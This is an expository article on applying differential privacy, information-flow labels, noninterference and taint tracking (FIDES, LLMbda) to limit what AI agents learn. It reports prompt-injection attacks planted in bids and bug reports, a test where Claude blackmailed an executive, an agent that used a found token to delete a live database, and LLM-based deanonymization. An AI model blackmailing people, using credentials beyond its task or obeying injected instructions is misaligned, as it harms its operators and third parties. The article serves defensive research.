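# Differential privacy budgets and information flow control as limits on what an AI agent can learn

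## Why limit what an agent learns, and what there is to measure

Information flow control and differential privacy are two ways to limit what someone can learn from data. Information flow control labels each piece of data, for example as "secret" or "public", and blocks any step that would move the data somewhere its label doesn't allow. Differential privacy adds random noise to the answers a database returns, so that no answer depends much on any one person's record. A privacy budget caps how much all the answers together may reveal. Computer scientists built both methods to protect data from analysts, programs and eavesdroppers. Now an AI agent often reads the data, and its operator may want to limit what the agent learns.

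An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. On each run, the model receives a context, which is all the text available to it, and writes either an answer or a tool call (a request such as "search the mailbox for chairs"). Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the context, and the model runs again. If the instructions are 200 words long and the search returns 5,000 words of email, the context for the second run is about 5,200 words long. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in such systems, also describes agents that keep a memory between sessions and exchange messages with other agents.

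Suppose a company with 1,000 employees uses an AI purchasing assistant that can reach the office mailbox, the payroll table, suppliers' sealed bids and the public web. The payroll table lists one of 16 pay bands for each employee, and for a reader with no other knowledge, all 16 are equally likely. The assistant may send email and place orders up to a spending limit. Its informational holdings are everything it has taken in and can still use, whether in its context, memory or files. These holdings are nearly empty on Monday morning. By Friday they may include every pay band and bid, even though the assistant's permissions and spending limit haven't changed.

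### How information becomes power

Bargaining gives the cleanest measure of what such a change is worth, because each side's gain is a number. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) reports bargaining games between AI agents in which only the information changed, while the models and rules stayed fixed. In one game, a seller with a private cost and a buyer with a private value haggle over a single good, and the shortest version allows one offer and one reply. With all ten models, sellers who made the offer gained more on average when they knew the buyer's exact value than when both sides knew only whether a profitable price existed. When the buyer made the offer, the same knowledge left sellers no better off, or worse off, with nine of the ten.

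Knowing the buyer's limit helps a seller who makes the only offer, because the seller can ask for a price just under it. The limit is of little use to a seller who can only say yes or no. The comparison is imperfect, since the buyer in the one-sided games also lost the hint that a deal was possible. In auctions with three buyers and three sellers, showing exact values only to the sellers raised their share with all four models tested.

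*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar bargain between a supplier and a purchaser. With a cost of 40 and a purchaser's ceiling of 120, a supplier that knew the ceiling took up to 56% of the 80 between them, a price of about 85. With a cost of 70 and a ceiling of 150, it took up to 68%, a price of about 124. Those are the highest values from a handful of runs, and the supplier's share did not rise steadily as it knew more. When the supplier knew that the purchaser was in a hurry and had no alternative, but did not know the ceiling, almost no deals closed.

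Information can also give leverage over people. In a test by the AI company Anthropic, its model Claude was given control of an email account with access to all the messages of a fictional firm. Claude read that an executive was having an affair and threatened to reveal it to his wife and superiors. In its account of the test, which *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces, Anthropic says it knew of no such case in real use. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that models from all the developers, not only Anthropic, resorted to blackmail, leaks or similar acts in at least some tests.

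Sometimes the information is itself a permission. In spring 2026 a coding agent at the software company PocketOS found an API token, a string of characters that a service accepts as proof of authority, in a file unrelated to its task. *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* (Ticong, 2026) reports the founder's account that the agent then deleted the company's live database and its backups at the hosting service Railway. The founder had created the token only to add and remove web domains. According to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, he did not know that it also carried authority over everything else in Railway's interface. An inventory of the agent's permissions would have listed the right to read files but not the authority that came with the token.

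### Does withholding knowledge make an agent safer?

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that it does. Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer, splits an agent's competence into intelligence (I), knowledge (K) and control (C). Knowledge is what the agent can read under its initial access, without running experiments or gaining new permissions. Control is the set of actions it can carry out. Intelligence is skill at picking hypotheses that turn out to be right, compared between agents with the same knowledge and the same computing budget. Each gets a score from 0 to 1, and competence is

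IKC + KC + C.

The first term stands for discovery, the second for the use of existing know-how, and the last for the raw effect of authority. Rewriting the formula as C(1 + K + IK) shows the order in which the factors matter. Competence falls to zero without control, but C remains without knowledge, so even an agent with top scores in I and K loses at most two thirds of its competence when knowledge is removed. Luuk calls the sum an accounting device and not a calibrated law, so the exact fraction should not be relied on. The PocketOS token also shows how quickly one factor can turn into another, since it was knowledge while it sat in the file and control once the agent used it. Luuk treats that conversion as a separate step, which independent approvals can slow down.

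Luuk concludes from this that a knowledge cutoff, a deliberate limit on what the agent can read, is a primary safety measure, and supports this with a simulation. An agent faces 100 possible facts, some of which it can test only after it has established others. It knows a certain share at the start. At each step it tests one hypothesis, which takes a fixed amount of time, and keeps it if it improves a score called fitness. With probability β, which stands for intelligence, it picks the best hypothesis available. Otherwise it picks at random from a pool that may also contain useless hypotheses. Timing stops when no further gains are within reach. Luuk ran six scenarios 100 times each at five levels of β, and calls an agent with β = 0.9 superintelligent and one with β = 0.1 regular.

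| Scenario | Known at start | Duds per real hypothesis | Time per test | Approval gates | Mean time, β = 0.9 | Mean time, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Connecting the dots | 70% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 12.2 | 22.0 |
| 1: Disaster waiting to happen | 70% | 3 | 1 | 0 | 13.1 | 97.8 |
| 2A: Digital | 10% | 9 | 1 | 0 | 10.5 | 90.3 |
| 2B: Digital with gates | 10% | 9 | 1 | 10 | 51.5 | 146 |
| 3A: Physical | 10% | 9 | 100 | 0 | 979 | 8,753 |
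| 3B: Physical with gates | 10% | 9 | 100 | 10 | 1,846 | 10,093 |

The long times in Luuk's low-knowledge scenarios come from the gates and from how long each test takes. Luuk writes that these scenarios take longer even for superintelligent agents, and that this confirms the value of restricting what an agent knows at the start. But in scenario 2A, the superintelligent agent begins with 10% of the facts and finishes in 10.5 steps, sooner than the agents that begin with 70%. In scenario 3A, each test takes 100 time units, so the agent's long total time amounts to only about 9.8 tests, which is fewer still.

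There is also no pair of scenarios that differs only in initial knowledge. Scenarios that start with 10% knowledge have more duds, and more interaction between facts, than those that start with 70%. The end point differs too, because agents confirmed roughly 9 to 12 hypotheses in every scenario. An agent that began with 10 facts stopped at about 20, and one that began with 70 stopped at about 80. A short time in 2A may just mean that the agent ran out of things it could test.

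Luuk did run the right comparison, between 10% and 70% knowledge with everything else held fixed, and reports that agents with less knowledge took longer. But the figures are unpublished and the agents again ended at different levels of fitness, so there is some support for the direction of the effect, but its size is unknown. The case for control is stronger, because scenarios 2A and 2B differ only in the gates, and the gates raise the superintelligent agent's time from 10.5 to 51.5. Lowering intelligence increases the time even more, raising it from 10.5 to 90.3 in scenario 2A. Luuk accepts this but argues that nobody could reduce a fast-improving system's intelligence in time, and that a less intelligent system is also less useful.

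The simulation also leaves out knowledge that an agent gains by reasoning alone, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's objection to depriving an AI of information applies to that kind of knowledge. I put more weight on the bargaining games as evidence that knowledge matters. In those games, the seller's knowledge helped provided the seller could act on it, as Luuk's formula would predict.

### What enters, what the agent can infer, what leaves

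Luuk's K has no unit, and nobody can measure it directly in a running agent. An operator can get closer to measuring it by asking what has entered the agent, what the agent can infer, and what can leave it, though the answers can differ widely.

Entry is the easiest to log, since each document passes through a tool on its way into the context. More information often enters than the task needs. If the purchasing assistant opens the payroll file to check one colleague's department, all 1,000 rows come in. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, reported on a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file, read all the computer's variables instead and leaked live passwords. Limiting what the assistant could read would have prevented the leak. Without a log of what enters, the owner will find it hard to tell what an agent has learned.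 *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* starts from the premise that agents obtain information that is hard for their principal, the person they work for, to observe.

An agent can infer facts that no single document states. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their LinkedIn pages, summarised their posts, and removed names, handles and other direct identifiers. By combining these summaries with what it found on the web, an agent correctly named 226 of the users (67%), and 90% of the names it put forward were right. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars. People who link their own LinkedIn page are easier to find than most pseudonymous users, as the team points out, so the rate for the average account is probably lower.

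Privacy work is usually concerned with what can leave the agent. Lahjouji and Colaco list the channels: the queries an agent writes, the arguments it passes to tools, its messages to other agents, what it stores in memory, and its final answer. If the purchasing assistant searches the web for a chair cheaper than the lowest sealed bid and includes the price in its query, the bid has left the company. But limiting what leaves does not limit how the agent itself can use the information. The PocketOS agent needed to send its token only to the service that had issued it. The assistant can use every bid to decide whom to haggle with and send out nothing except an order. So when a developer states in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to run, that an agent "does not know" something, it matters a good deal whether the developer means that the information never entered the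 agent or that the agent cannot infer it.

### The agent in the observer's place

The older tools all assume an observer and a secret. In differential privacy, the observer is an analyst who queries a database and sees the answers. In information flow control, it is anyone who can see the public outputs of a program that works on secret inputs. Lahjouji and Colaco note that the field's foundations suit data at rest and one-time releases. They revisit each foundation for agents, mostly treating the agent as a route by which data reaches someone else.

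To limit what the agent learns, an operator has to treat it as the observer, the role previously held by the analyst or the eavesdropper. The secret is then the payroll table, and the observer's view is the agent's context. The software that answers the tool call has to enforce the limit before the result reaches the context. A filter on outgoing mail acts too late, because the agent has already read the text. The agent also has unusual advantages as an observer. It chooses each query after reading the last answer, it can make thousands of queries, and it has other information from training or the web. A guarantee about the payroll tool covers only what comes through that tool, so it doesn't limit what the agent learns elsewhere.

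### Bits, and what processing cannot add

Information theory supplies a unit for all this. Say the assistant knows nothing about the pay of an employee named Ana. Its prior, the set of probabilities it starts with, gives each of the 16 bands a chance of 1/16. Now the payroll tool reports that Ana is in the top eight. The posterior, the probabilities after the observation, is 1/8 for each of those eight bands and zero for the others. Entropy measures the uncertainty in such a spread:

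H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where X is the unknown band and the sum runs over its possible values. For n equally likely values this comes to log₂ n, so Ana's band carries 4 bits of uncertainty before the report and 3 bits after it. One bit halves the equally likely possibilities. If the bands are independent of each other, the whole payroll table holds 4,000 bits, or 500 bytes, about as much as a short email.

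Most observations are less tidy. Suppose the assistant asks whether Ana is in the top four bands. A yes, with a chance of one in four, leaves 4 possibilities and gains 2 bits. A no leaves 12 possibilities and gains only about 0.42 bits. The average over both answers, weighted by their chances, is about 0.81 bits. That average is the mutual information between the secret X and the observation Y:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

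where H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains once Y is known. Noise lowers it. If the tool answers the top-eight question truthfully nine times in ten and lies otherwise, the answer is worth about 0.53 bits instead of 1.

These figures assume an observer who updates its beliefs perfectly. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* models an agent's beliefs the same way and adds that language models only approximate this updating by reasoning over their context. A real model may therefore learn less from a document than the document contains.

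It cannot get more. The data-processing inequality is a theorem that processing an observation adds no information about the secret behind it. If the payroll tool computes Y from Ana's band X, and the agent computes Z from Y alone, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

Once the tool has released one bit about Ana's band, an agent can learn at most one bit about it from that answer, even with a cleverer model, a longer chain of reasoning or a thousand copies working together. When the observer is an agent, the main attraction of counting bits is that this limit holds however intelligent the agent is, since intelligence is the one factor in Luuk's formula that an operator may be unable to judge.

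The words "from Y alone" matter because measuring each file separately can miss what an agent learns by combining them. Suppose the payroll office masks the table by adding a random number from 0 to 15 to each band, wrapping round to 0 after 15, and sends the list of random numbers in a separate email. The masked table and the email each give 0 bits about anybody's pay on their own, but an assistant that holds both has all 4 bits for each of the 1,000 employees.

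## Flow labels and type systems: proving that a secret has no effect

Information flow control avoids the problem of the masked payroll table by tracking labels instead of counting bits. Whatever a program computes from labelled data receives the same label or a stricter one, so the masked table keeps its payroll label even though it holds 0 bits about anybody's pay until a reader adds the random numbers. If the labels pass certain checks, the operator has a proof that the payroll table had no effect on what the agent saw.

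### Labels and their order

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) gives the rules such labels must follow. A policy consists of a finite set of labels and an ordering, where A ⊑ B means that data labelled A may flow to a place labelled B. Anything computed from data labelled A and data labelled B gets the label A ⊔ B, called their join. In the simplest policy, the labels are public and secret, with public ⊑ secret but not the reverse. The sum of a public number and a secret one is then secret.

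If A ⊑ B and B ⊑ C, then A ⊑ C must also hold, because a program that may copy a to b and then b to c can in effect copy a to c. The join of A and B must be the lowest label to which both may flow. If it were any higher, the policy could forbid a program from storing the product of two numbers where it may store either number alone. A set of labels with these properties, and with a lowest label for constants, is a lattice.

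Labels can also be sets. In Denning's example of a database with medical, financial and criminal records, a mixture of medical and financial data may flow only to places whose label includes both. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes labels that list who may read the data, so the join of two labels is the overlap of their lists.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, illustrate their work on agents with a lattice of four labels, which combines confidentiality (public or secret) with integrity (trusted or untrusted). For the purchasing assistant it might look like this:

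| Label | Example | May flow to |
|---|---|---|
| Public, trusted | The company's own address | All four labels |
| Public, untrusted | A page from the web | Public untrusted, secret untrusted |
| Secret, trusted | The payroll table | Secret trusted, secret untrusted |
| Secret, untrusted | A supplier's sealed bid | Secret untrusted only |

Integrity labels are ordered trusted ⊑ untrusted because trusted data may flow anywhere, while untrusted data must stay out of places that influence important actions. A web page is public and untrusted, and payroll data is secret and trusted, so neither may flow to a place meant for the other. If a program combines the two, the result takes the join of their labels, which is secret and untrusted.

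The join also restricts which policies labels can express, because a place that may receive both A and B may also receive A ⊔ B. Denning notes that a database can control access to names, salaries and name-salary pairs separately. Under these labels, however, an assistant cleared for both names and salaries is automatically cleared for the pairs. To keep the pairs from it, the operator has to withhold one of the two lists.

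### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined what the labels should guarantee. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second group sees. To make this exact, they treat a system as a machine that receives a sequence w of commands, each from a named user. Let out(w, u) be what user u sees after w, and let w∖G be the same sequence without the commands from group G. Then G does not interfere with u if

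out(w, u) = out(w∖G, u) for every possible w.

Suppose G is the payroll clerks and u is the assistant. Removing everything the clerks typed must leave the assistant's screen unchanged. If a clerk creates a file called "redundancies" and the assistant asks for it, the system must therefore reply as if the file didn't exist, because "access denied" would reveal that it does.

For a program that works on stored data, it is easier to compare two runs. Let s be the payroll table, p everything else that the program reads, and V(s, p) the agent's view, meaning all that reaches its context. Noninterference then means that

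V(s, p) = V(s′, p) for all s, s′ and p.

The agent's view is the same whatever the secret is. This guarantee holds however many queries the agent makes and however intelligent it is. If the first answer is the same under both payroll tables, the agent's next query will be the same too, and so will the answer to it. A thousand carefully chosen queries therefore reveal no more than one. Greater intelligence doesn't help either, because the agent sees no difference to reason from.

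The agent may still know something about pay from the other inputs, such as a job advertisement on the web that gives a salary range. In the notation of mutual information, noninterference gives I(S;V|P) = 0, so the view adds nothing about the payroll table to what the other inputs already show. Goguen and Meseguer explicitly leave out the inference of unauthorised facts from authorised ones, which they call the aggregation problem. The agent that named 226 Hacker News users exploited this gap by combining only public data, whose join is also labelled public.

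Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs can differ even when no secret has changed. The definition therefore has to compare the probabilities of outcomes, not just which outcomes are possible. Smith's *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis* shows why with an example program. One part of the program copies a secret number between 1 and 100 into a public variable, and another part writes a random number from 1 to 100 into the same variable. A coin toss decides which part runs last and overwrites the other's value. Every number is a possible result whatever the secret is, but the secret itself comes up with probability 101/200 and each other number with probability 1/200.

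Probabilistic noninterference rules out this program because it requires each view to have the same probability whatever the secret is. Garby and colleagues prove that every program in a small language for building agents satisfies a version of this condition. The masked payroll table satisfies the condition only until the agent receives the random numbers, so V has to include everything the agent ever receives.

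### A type system that rejects leaks

Nobody can test noninterference by trying every payroll table, because 1,000 employees and 16 bands allow 16¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, showed how a compiler can check a program's text before it runs. Volpano, Smith and Irvine (1996), in *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis*, turned this check into a type system and proved that programs that pass it satisfy noninterference. Types in their system record labels, whereas ordinary types prevent errors such as multiplying a number by a word.

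Suppose a program reads a sealed bid into a secret variable, bid, and shows the assistant a public variable, flag, which starts at 0. The line "flag := bid" copies the secret directly, which makes it an explicit flow. The line

if bid > 1,000,000 then flag := 1

copies no part of the bid, but an assistant that sees flag learns whether the bid is above 1 million. This is an implicit flow. It can be as damaging as the explicit kind, since 20 comparisons that each halve the range would pin down any whole-dollar bid up to about 1.05 million.

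To catch implicit flows, the checker keeps a label for the program counter, which is the computer's record of the instruction it has reached. This label, pc, reflects the information that decided whether the program would get to that instruction, and it starts as public. Chong, in the lecture series *Language-Based Security*, states the rules in this form:

- An expression takes the join of the labels of everything in it, and constants are public.
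- The assignment x := e passes only if label(e) ⊔ pc ⊑ label(x).
- Inside a branch or loop that depends on a condition b, pc rises to pc ⊔ label(b).

In the example, the condition "bid > 1,000,000" combines a secret variable with a constant, so it is secret, and pc becomes secret inside the branch. The assignment flag := 1 then passes only if public ⊔ secret ⊑ public, which reduces to secret ⊑ public and is false. The checker rejects the program because the decision to write 1 depends on a secret, even though the value 1 is public. If flag were labeled secret, the program would pass, but the assistant could no longer see flag.

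Volpano and colleagues reach the same conclusion without a separate pc. They give every command a type. A command of type secret may assign only to secret variables, and a secret condition may control only commands of that type.

Their theorem concerns two runs of a program that has passed the check. If the two starting memories agree on every variable at or below some label, the final memories also agree on those variables, provided both runs finish. Loops show why this holds. If a loop's condition is public, both runs evaluate it identically and take the same path. If the condition is secret, the runs may take different paths, but nothing inside the loop can write to a public variable, so the public variables stay equal. The guarantee covers only the checked program. An operator can apply the check to the software that prepares an agent's context, while *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou,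 D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) applies it to code that the agent itself writes.

The checker also rejects some harmless programs. Denning and Denning show that no procedure can pick out exactly the secure ones, because it would have to decide whether a line such as "if f(x) halts then y := 0" ever changes y. That would require solving the halting problem, which is impossible. Their compiler therefore rejects any program whose text contains a forbidden flow, even in a branch that can never run.

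### Checking labels while the program runs

Taint tracking attaches labels to values as a program runs and updates them at each step. It catches explicit flows and, with a pc label, assignments in branches that the program takes, but it can miss leaks through branches that the program doesn't take. Denning discusses a program by the computer scientist J. S. Fenton that exploits this. In the version below, the secret variable high is true if the bid is above 1 million, and constants are public.

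1. temp := false; copy := false
2. if not high then temp := true
3. if not temp then copy := true

| After line | If high is true | If high is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | temp false (public), copy false (public) | temp false (public), copy false (public) |
| 2 | temp still false (public) | temp true (secret) |
| 3 | copy true (public) | copy still false (public) |

In both runs, copy ends up equal to high and still has a public label. When high is true, the program skips the assignment on line 2, so the tracker never marks temp as secret. Garby and colleagues describe the same leak in CaMeL, a recent defence for AI agents. The type system catches this leak because line 2 forces temp to be secret and line 3 then forces copy to be secret, so a program that declares copy public fails the type check.

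Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) explain the difference in their survey, *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, by noting that confidentiality is a property of all the paths a program could take. A tracker follows only one path, while a type checker checks every branch and so can be both safer and more accurate. After an if-statement, the type checker can lower pc again, because the program reaches the next line whatever the condition was.

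Denning proposes repairing the tracker by having the compiler insert an instruction after line 2 that marks temp as secret whether or not the assignment happened. Fenton also proved that run-time checks are sufficient if every variable has a fixed label, since the tracker then blocks the forbidden assignment and the public variable keeps its old value in either case. But the tracker has to block it silently, because Denning warns that a program could cause violations on purpose so that somebody who reads the log of aborted operations can work out the secret. An agent that receives the message "blocked by policy" could work out the secret in the same way.

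### Endless loops and timing

A program can also leak a secret by failing to finish. Smith's example is a loop that runs forever if a secret is anything but 0. It writes to no public variable, so it passes the type check, and the theorem doesn't apply because one of the two runs never ends. Each run gives away at most one bit, a leak that most researchers accept. But Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL's tracker sits inside an untracked retry loop, so an attacker can rerun the program and collect a bit each time. Four attempts, each testing one binary digit, would reveal Ana's pay band.

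Running time is harder to control because it depends on hardware details that don't appear in the program. Smith describes a program that updates one of two arrays, depending on a secret, and then always updates the first array. The program takes the same number of steps either way, but on one server it took twice as long when the secret was 0, because the two arrays kept displacing each other from the processor's cache. Denning and Denning say their compiler can't certify that a program is free of leaks through running time, power consumption, noise or electromagnetic radiation.

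Sabelfeld and Myers stress that which of these channels matter depends on what the observer can detect. A purchasing assistant is unlikely to measure a server's power consumption, but it may well see time stamps and error messages. The operator could make the payroll tool reply after a fixed delay, longer than its slowest run, and give the same reply whenever it fails.

### Declassification

Many useful programs break noninterference by design. A password checker has to reveal whether a guess was right, and each rejected guess rules out one possibility. Smith also mentions census totals, which depend on every individual return, and encrypted messages, which depend on the original text. The purchasing assistant has to learn which supplier won, which depends on the sealed bids.

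Programmers therefore use declassification, a deliberate release of labelled data to a less restricted place. An example in code might be "winner := declassify(lowest bidder)". Smith cites a network poker program of about 4,500 lines, whose programmers had to declassify data at several points, for instance to treat encrypted cards as public. The theorem no longer holds once a program can declassify data, and nothing in the basic construct prevents a programmer from writing "declassify(all bids)". Volpano and colleagues found the same problem with a command that relabels untrusted data as trusted. Adding it rules out their soundness proof, and they found it hard to say what guarantee would remain.

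Robust declassification restores part of the guarantee by using the integrity half of the label. Under the rule Chong gives, both the released data and pc at that point must be trusted, so an outsider can't influence what is released or whether the release happens. Suppose a supplier's email contains a number, and the program releases the payroll row with that number. The join makes the selected row untrusted, so the rule forbids the release. The rule also forbids releasing a fixed row if the email determines whether the release happens.

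This rule is demanding when the agent is the observer, because an operator who wants to limit the agent can hardly trust its requests, especially after it has read the web. If the agent asks for the department of employee 417, its request picks the row and triggers the release, and the rule forbids both. The operator can instead release something that doesn't depend on the request, such as a list of everyone's departments, or have trusted code check the request and relabel it as trusted, which is called endorsement. Garby and colleagues make endorsement an explicit command that an auditor can find in the program, and they prove that it leaves the guarantee for secrets intact. Robustness restricts only who controls a release, so a trusted programmer can still release the whole table.

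### Label creep

Without declassification, labels tend to rise until almost everything is restricted, because a join can never be lower than the labels it combines. Sabelfeld and Myers call this label creep. It is worst in systems that keep one label for a whole process. ADEPT-50, an early military system that Denning discusses, gave each process the join of the labels of all the files it had opened. If the purchasing assistant's software worked this way, opening a web page would make it untrusted, and opening the payroll table to look up a department would also make it secret. It could then no longer send a supplier an order for chairs, even though the order doesn't depend on anyone's pay.

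Within a single process, a label that never falls closes Fenton's leak, but it also makes every later result secret. Denning shows that the leak reopens if one process runs line 2 and another then runs line 3, because the second process starts with a fresh label and temp may still be marked public. Sabelfeld and Myers judge that label creep makes run-time labelling too restrictive for general use. Type systems have less label creep, since pc can fall again after each branch, but it still occurs. Denning and Denning give the example of a library procedure that has to accept data of any kind. If its inputs have fixed labels, the programmer must declare them at the highest level, and the output is then at the highest level even when a caller passes in public data. For procedures whose results depend only on their inputs and on constants, they solve this by giving the output the join of the labels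 actually supplied. The problem is severe for a language model's context, because any word in it may affect any word of the output.

### A yes or no, without an amount

A label certificate covers each kind of information separately. Suppose the labels are sets drawn from payroll, bids and mailbox. If a context is labelled {bids}, the operator has a proof that the payroll table and the mailbox could not have affected it, except through timing, termination or declassified data. For the bids, the label means only that the checker could not rule out an effect.

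Nothing records the size of that effect. The context has the label {bids} both when the assistant has seen only whether one bid exceeds 1 million and when it has seen every bid in full. An operator who collected the labels over a week could count the kinds of information that had reached the assistant, but that count would stop rising once each kind had arrived, however much more the assistant read.

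## Taint tracking in AI agents

A compiler can check a program before it runs, but most AI agents have no program text to check in advance, because the model writes each tool call only after reading the last result. Developers therefore track labels while the agent runs, so far mainly to stop prompt injection, an attack in which somebody hides instructions in an email or web page and the model obeys them. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, does this by keeping a running label for everything the model has read. The same label could help an operator find out what information an agent holds.

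### How FIDES works

An agent's planner uses a language model to choose the next step. FIDES labels every message in the conversation and keeps a context label, the join of all those labels. It assigns the context label to whatever the model writes next.

Suppose a manager asks the purchasing assistant to send three sealed bids to the finance director. With a context label and nothing else, the run would go like this:

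1. The manager's request is public and trusted, so the context label is public and trusted.
2. The assistant calls a tool that fetches the bids. The tool labels them secret and untrusted, because outsiders wrote them, and the context label rises to secret and untrusted.
3. The model writes a call to the messaging tool. The call takes the context label, so it is untrusted.
4. Before the messaging tool runs, a policy check compares the labels with the tool's policy and blocks the call.

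The policies come in two main kinds. An integrity policy allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision to take it is trusted. A confidentiality policy allows a tool to send data only if every recipient may read that data. In step 4 the integrity policy blocks the message, even though the finance director is allowed to see the bids, because a supplier could have written "send me the other bids" into its own bid.

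FIDES avoids this with variables. When a result's label is too high to flow into the context, FIDES stores the result under a new name, such as #bids_0, and shows the model only the name, so the context label stays public and trusted. The model then writes a call that sends #bids_0 to the finance director, and FIDES replaces the name with the bids when the tool runs. The decision to send is now trusted, although the message body isn't, and an operator can write a policy that accepts this combination.

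Variables let a planner use data it never reads, which limits what it learns. The planner can forward the bids, file them or pass them to another tool, and its context is the same whatever the bids contain. The structure of a result can still reveal some information. For example, if FIDES hides the subject and body of each email separately, the planner sees how many emails there are.

Many tasks require a model to read the data. The planner can call a tool named "inspect", which copies a variable into the planner's context and raises the context label. It can also send the variable to a quarantined model, a second language model that has no tools. The quarantined model's answer goes into a new variable, whose label is at least as strict as those of the inputs. The assistant could have the bids summarised this way and send the summary on without the planner reading either. But the quarantined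 model does read the bids, so a developer who says that "the agent" doesn't know them is right only about the planner.

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls and the same final answer solve it whatever the data are. Forwarding the bids is such a task. "Order the chairs if any bid is under budget, and otherwise ask for new bids" is data-dependent, because the planner has to learn something about the bids to know which tool to call. FIDES can limit what the planner learns to a yes-or-no answer, which the quarantined model produces and the planner then inspects.

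### What FIDES stops and what it costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the chat service Slack. It has 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals. They paired each task with every attacker goal in the same setting and planted the attacker's instructions in data that the agent's tools return. AgentDojo has no security labels, so they added their own, marking a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it.

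Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 21 succeeded against FIDES. With policy checks on, none succeeded against either, although the benchmark's automatic scoring counted three against FIDES, which the team discounted after reading the runs. The team took its labels from the attacks, so the result confirms that the checks work when the labels are right, but not that an operator would have labelled the right fields beforehand.

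Agents complete fewer tasks with taint tracking. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed with GPT-4o when not under attack, and the last column is the unweighted average of the four settings.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Basic, policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
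| FIDES, no policy checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 60.6 |
| FIDES, policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

With policy checks on, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent, and the lead grew to 16 points with OpenAI's reasoning model o1. With policy checks off, it trailed the basic agent by 23.7 points with GPT-4o but by only 6.3 with o1. That gap measures how much trouble a model has working through variables. Both models date from 2024, and the gap shrinks as models improve, so FIDES would probably trail by less with current ones. Some losses will remain however good the model is, because many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the integrity policy forbids.

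The test did not measure how many tasks an agent would complete if FIDES hid confidential data from it as well as untrusted data. The design allows both, but the team created variables only for untrusted data. Under those settings, the sealed bids would go into a variable because outsiders wrote them. The payroll table is secret but trusted, so all 1,000 rows would go straight into the planner's context.

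In one banking run, the planner also worked around a hidden field. The user had asked the agent to change the password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transactions' subject lines but not their dates and amounts. The agent judged one large amount suspicious and changed the password without reading the hidden text.

### The release in Microsoft's Agent Framework

On 20 May 2026 Microsoft announced FIDES as an experimental part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) illustrates it with an agent that sorts bug reports for a software project. An attacker files a public report with a hidden instruction to open the file .env, where programmers often keep passwords, and post the contents as a comment. When the agent reads the report, the context label becomes untrusted. If the model follows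 the instruction, the framework lets it open the file but labels both the contents and the context private. The commenting tool accepts only public contexts, so the framework blocks the comment or asks a person to approve it.

The passwords don't reach the attacker, but the agent has read them. The default settings wouldn't prevent the agent from reading them, because they hide only untrusted results from the model, and the file counts as trusted.

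The framework also treats a tool as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label it. If the payroll tool had no label, the whole table could enter the context without changing the context label. Microsoft has asked for comments on this default and is considering a stricter one. The framework does record the labels and the policy decision for every tool call, so an operator can look up which call raised the context label and when.

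GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding assistant, uses a similar context label. This version covers only selected tools from GitHub's own server, and Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes it as experimental too.

### What explicit secrecy leaves open

The guarantee behind FIDES is weaker than noninterference. Costa and colleagues prove that label tracking can enforce explicit secrecy, which concerns one path at a time. A path is a particular sequence of steps, including the tool calls and what the model put in them. Let g be the total effect of that path on the stored data, and write d₁ ≈ d₂ if two states of the data agree on everything public. Explicit secrecy then requires that, for the path the agent takes from d₁,

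g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂) whenever d₁ ≈ d₂.

No secret ends up in a public place along that path, but a secret may have determined which path the agent took. Suppose the assistant inspects the bids and then calls either "close tender" or "extend tender", depending on whether the lowest bid is within budget. Neither call contains any part of a bid, so both paths satisfy explicit secrecy. Anyone who sees the public notice can still work out whether a bid was within budget. The order of two calls could reveal just as much. Such leaks are implicit flows, with the model's choice in place of an if-statement.

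Costa and colleagues accept this leak because they consider noninterference too restrictive for agents. It would in effect forbid an agent from using any tool that may write something public after using one that may read a secret. Their proof also assumes that the model always gives the same output for the same input, and leaves out timing and the length of network messages.

Explicit secrecy also does not limit what the agent itself learns, because it protects secrets from an outsider who watches the public data. The property can hold even when a planner has inspected every bid.

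### LLMbda and the price of noninterference

Garby and colleagues' LLMbda, a language for building agents, covers the case that explicit secrecy leaves out. It labels every value and the conversation with the model, and its pc label applies even to code the model writes during the run. Under LLMbda, the choice between closing and extending the tender would be secret, so a public notice could not depend on it.

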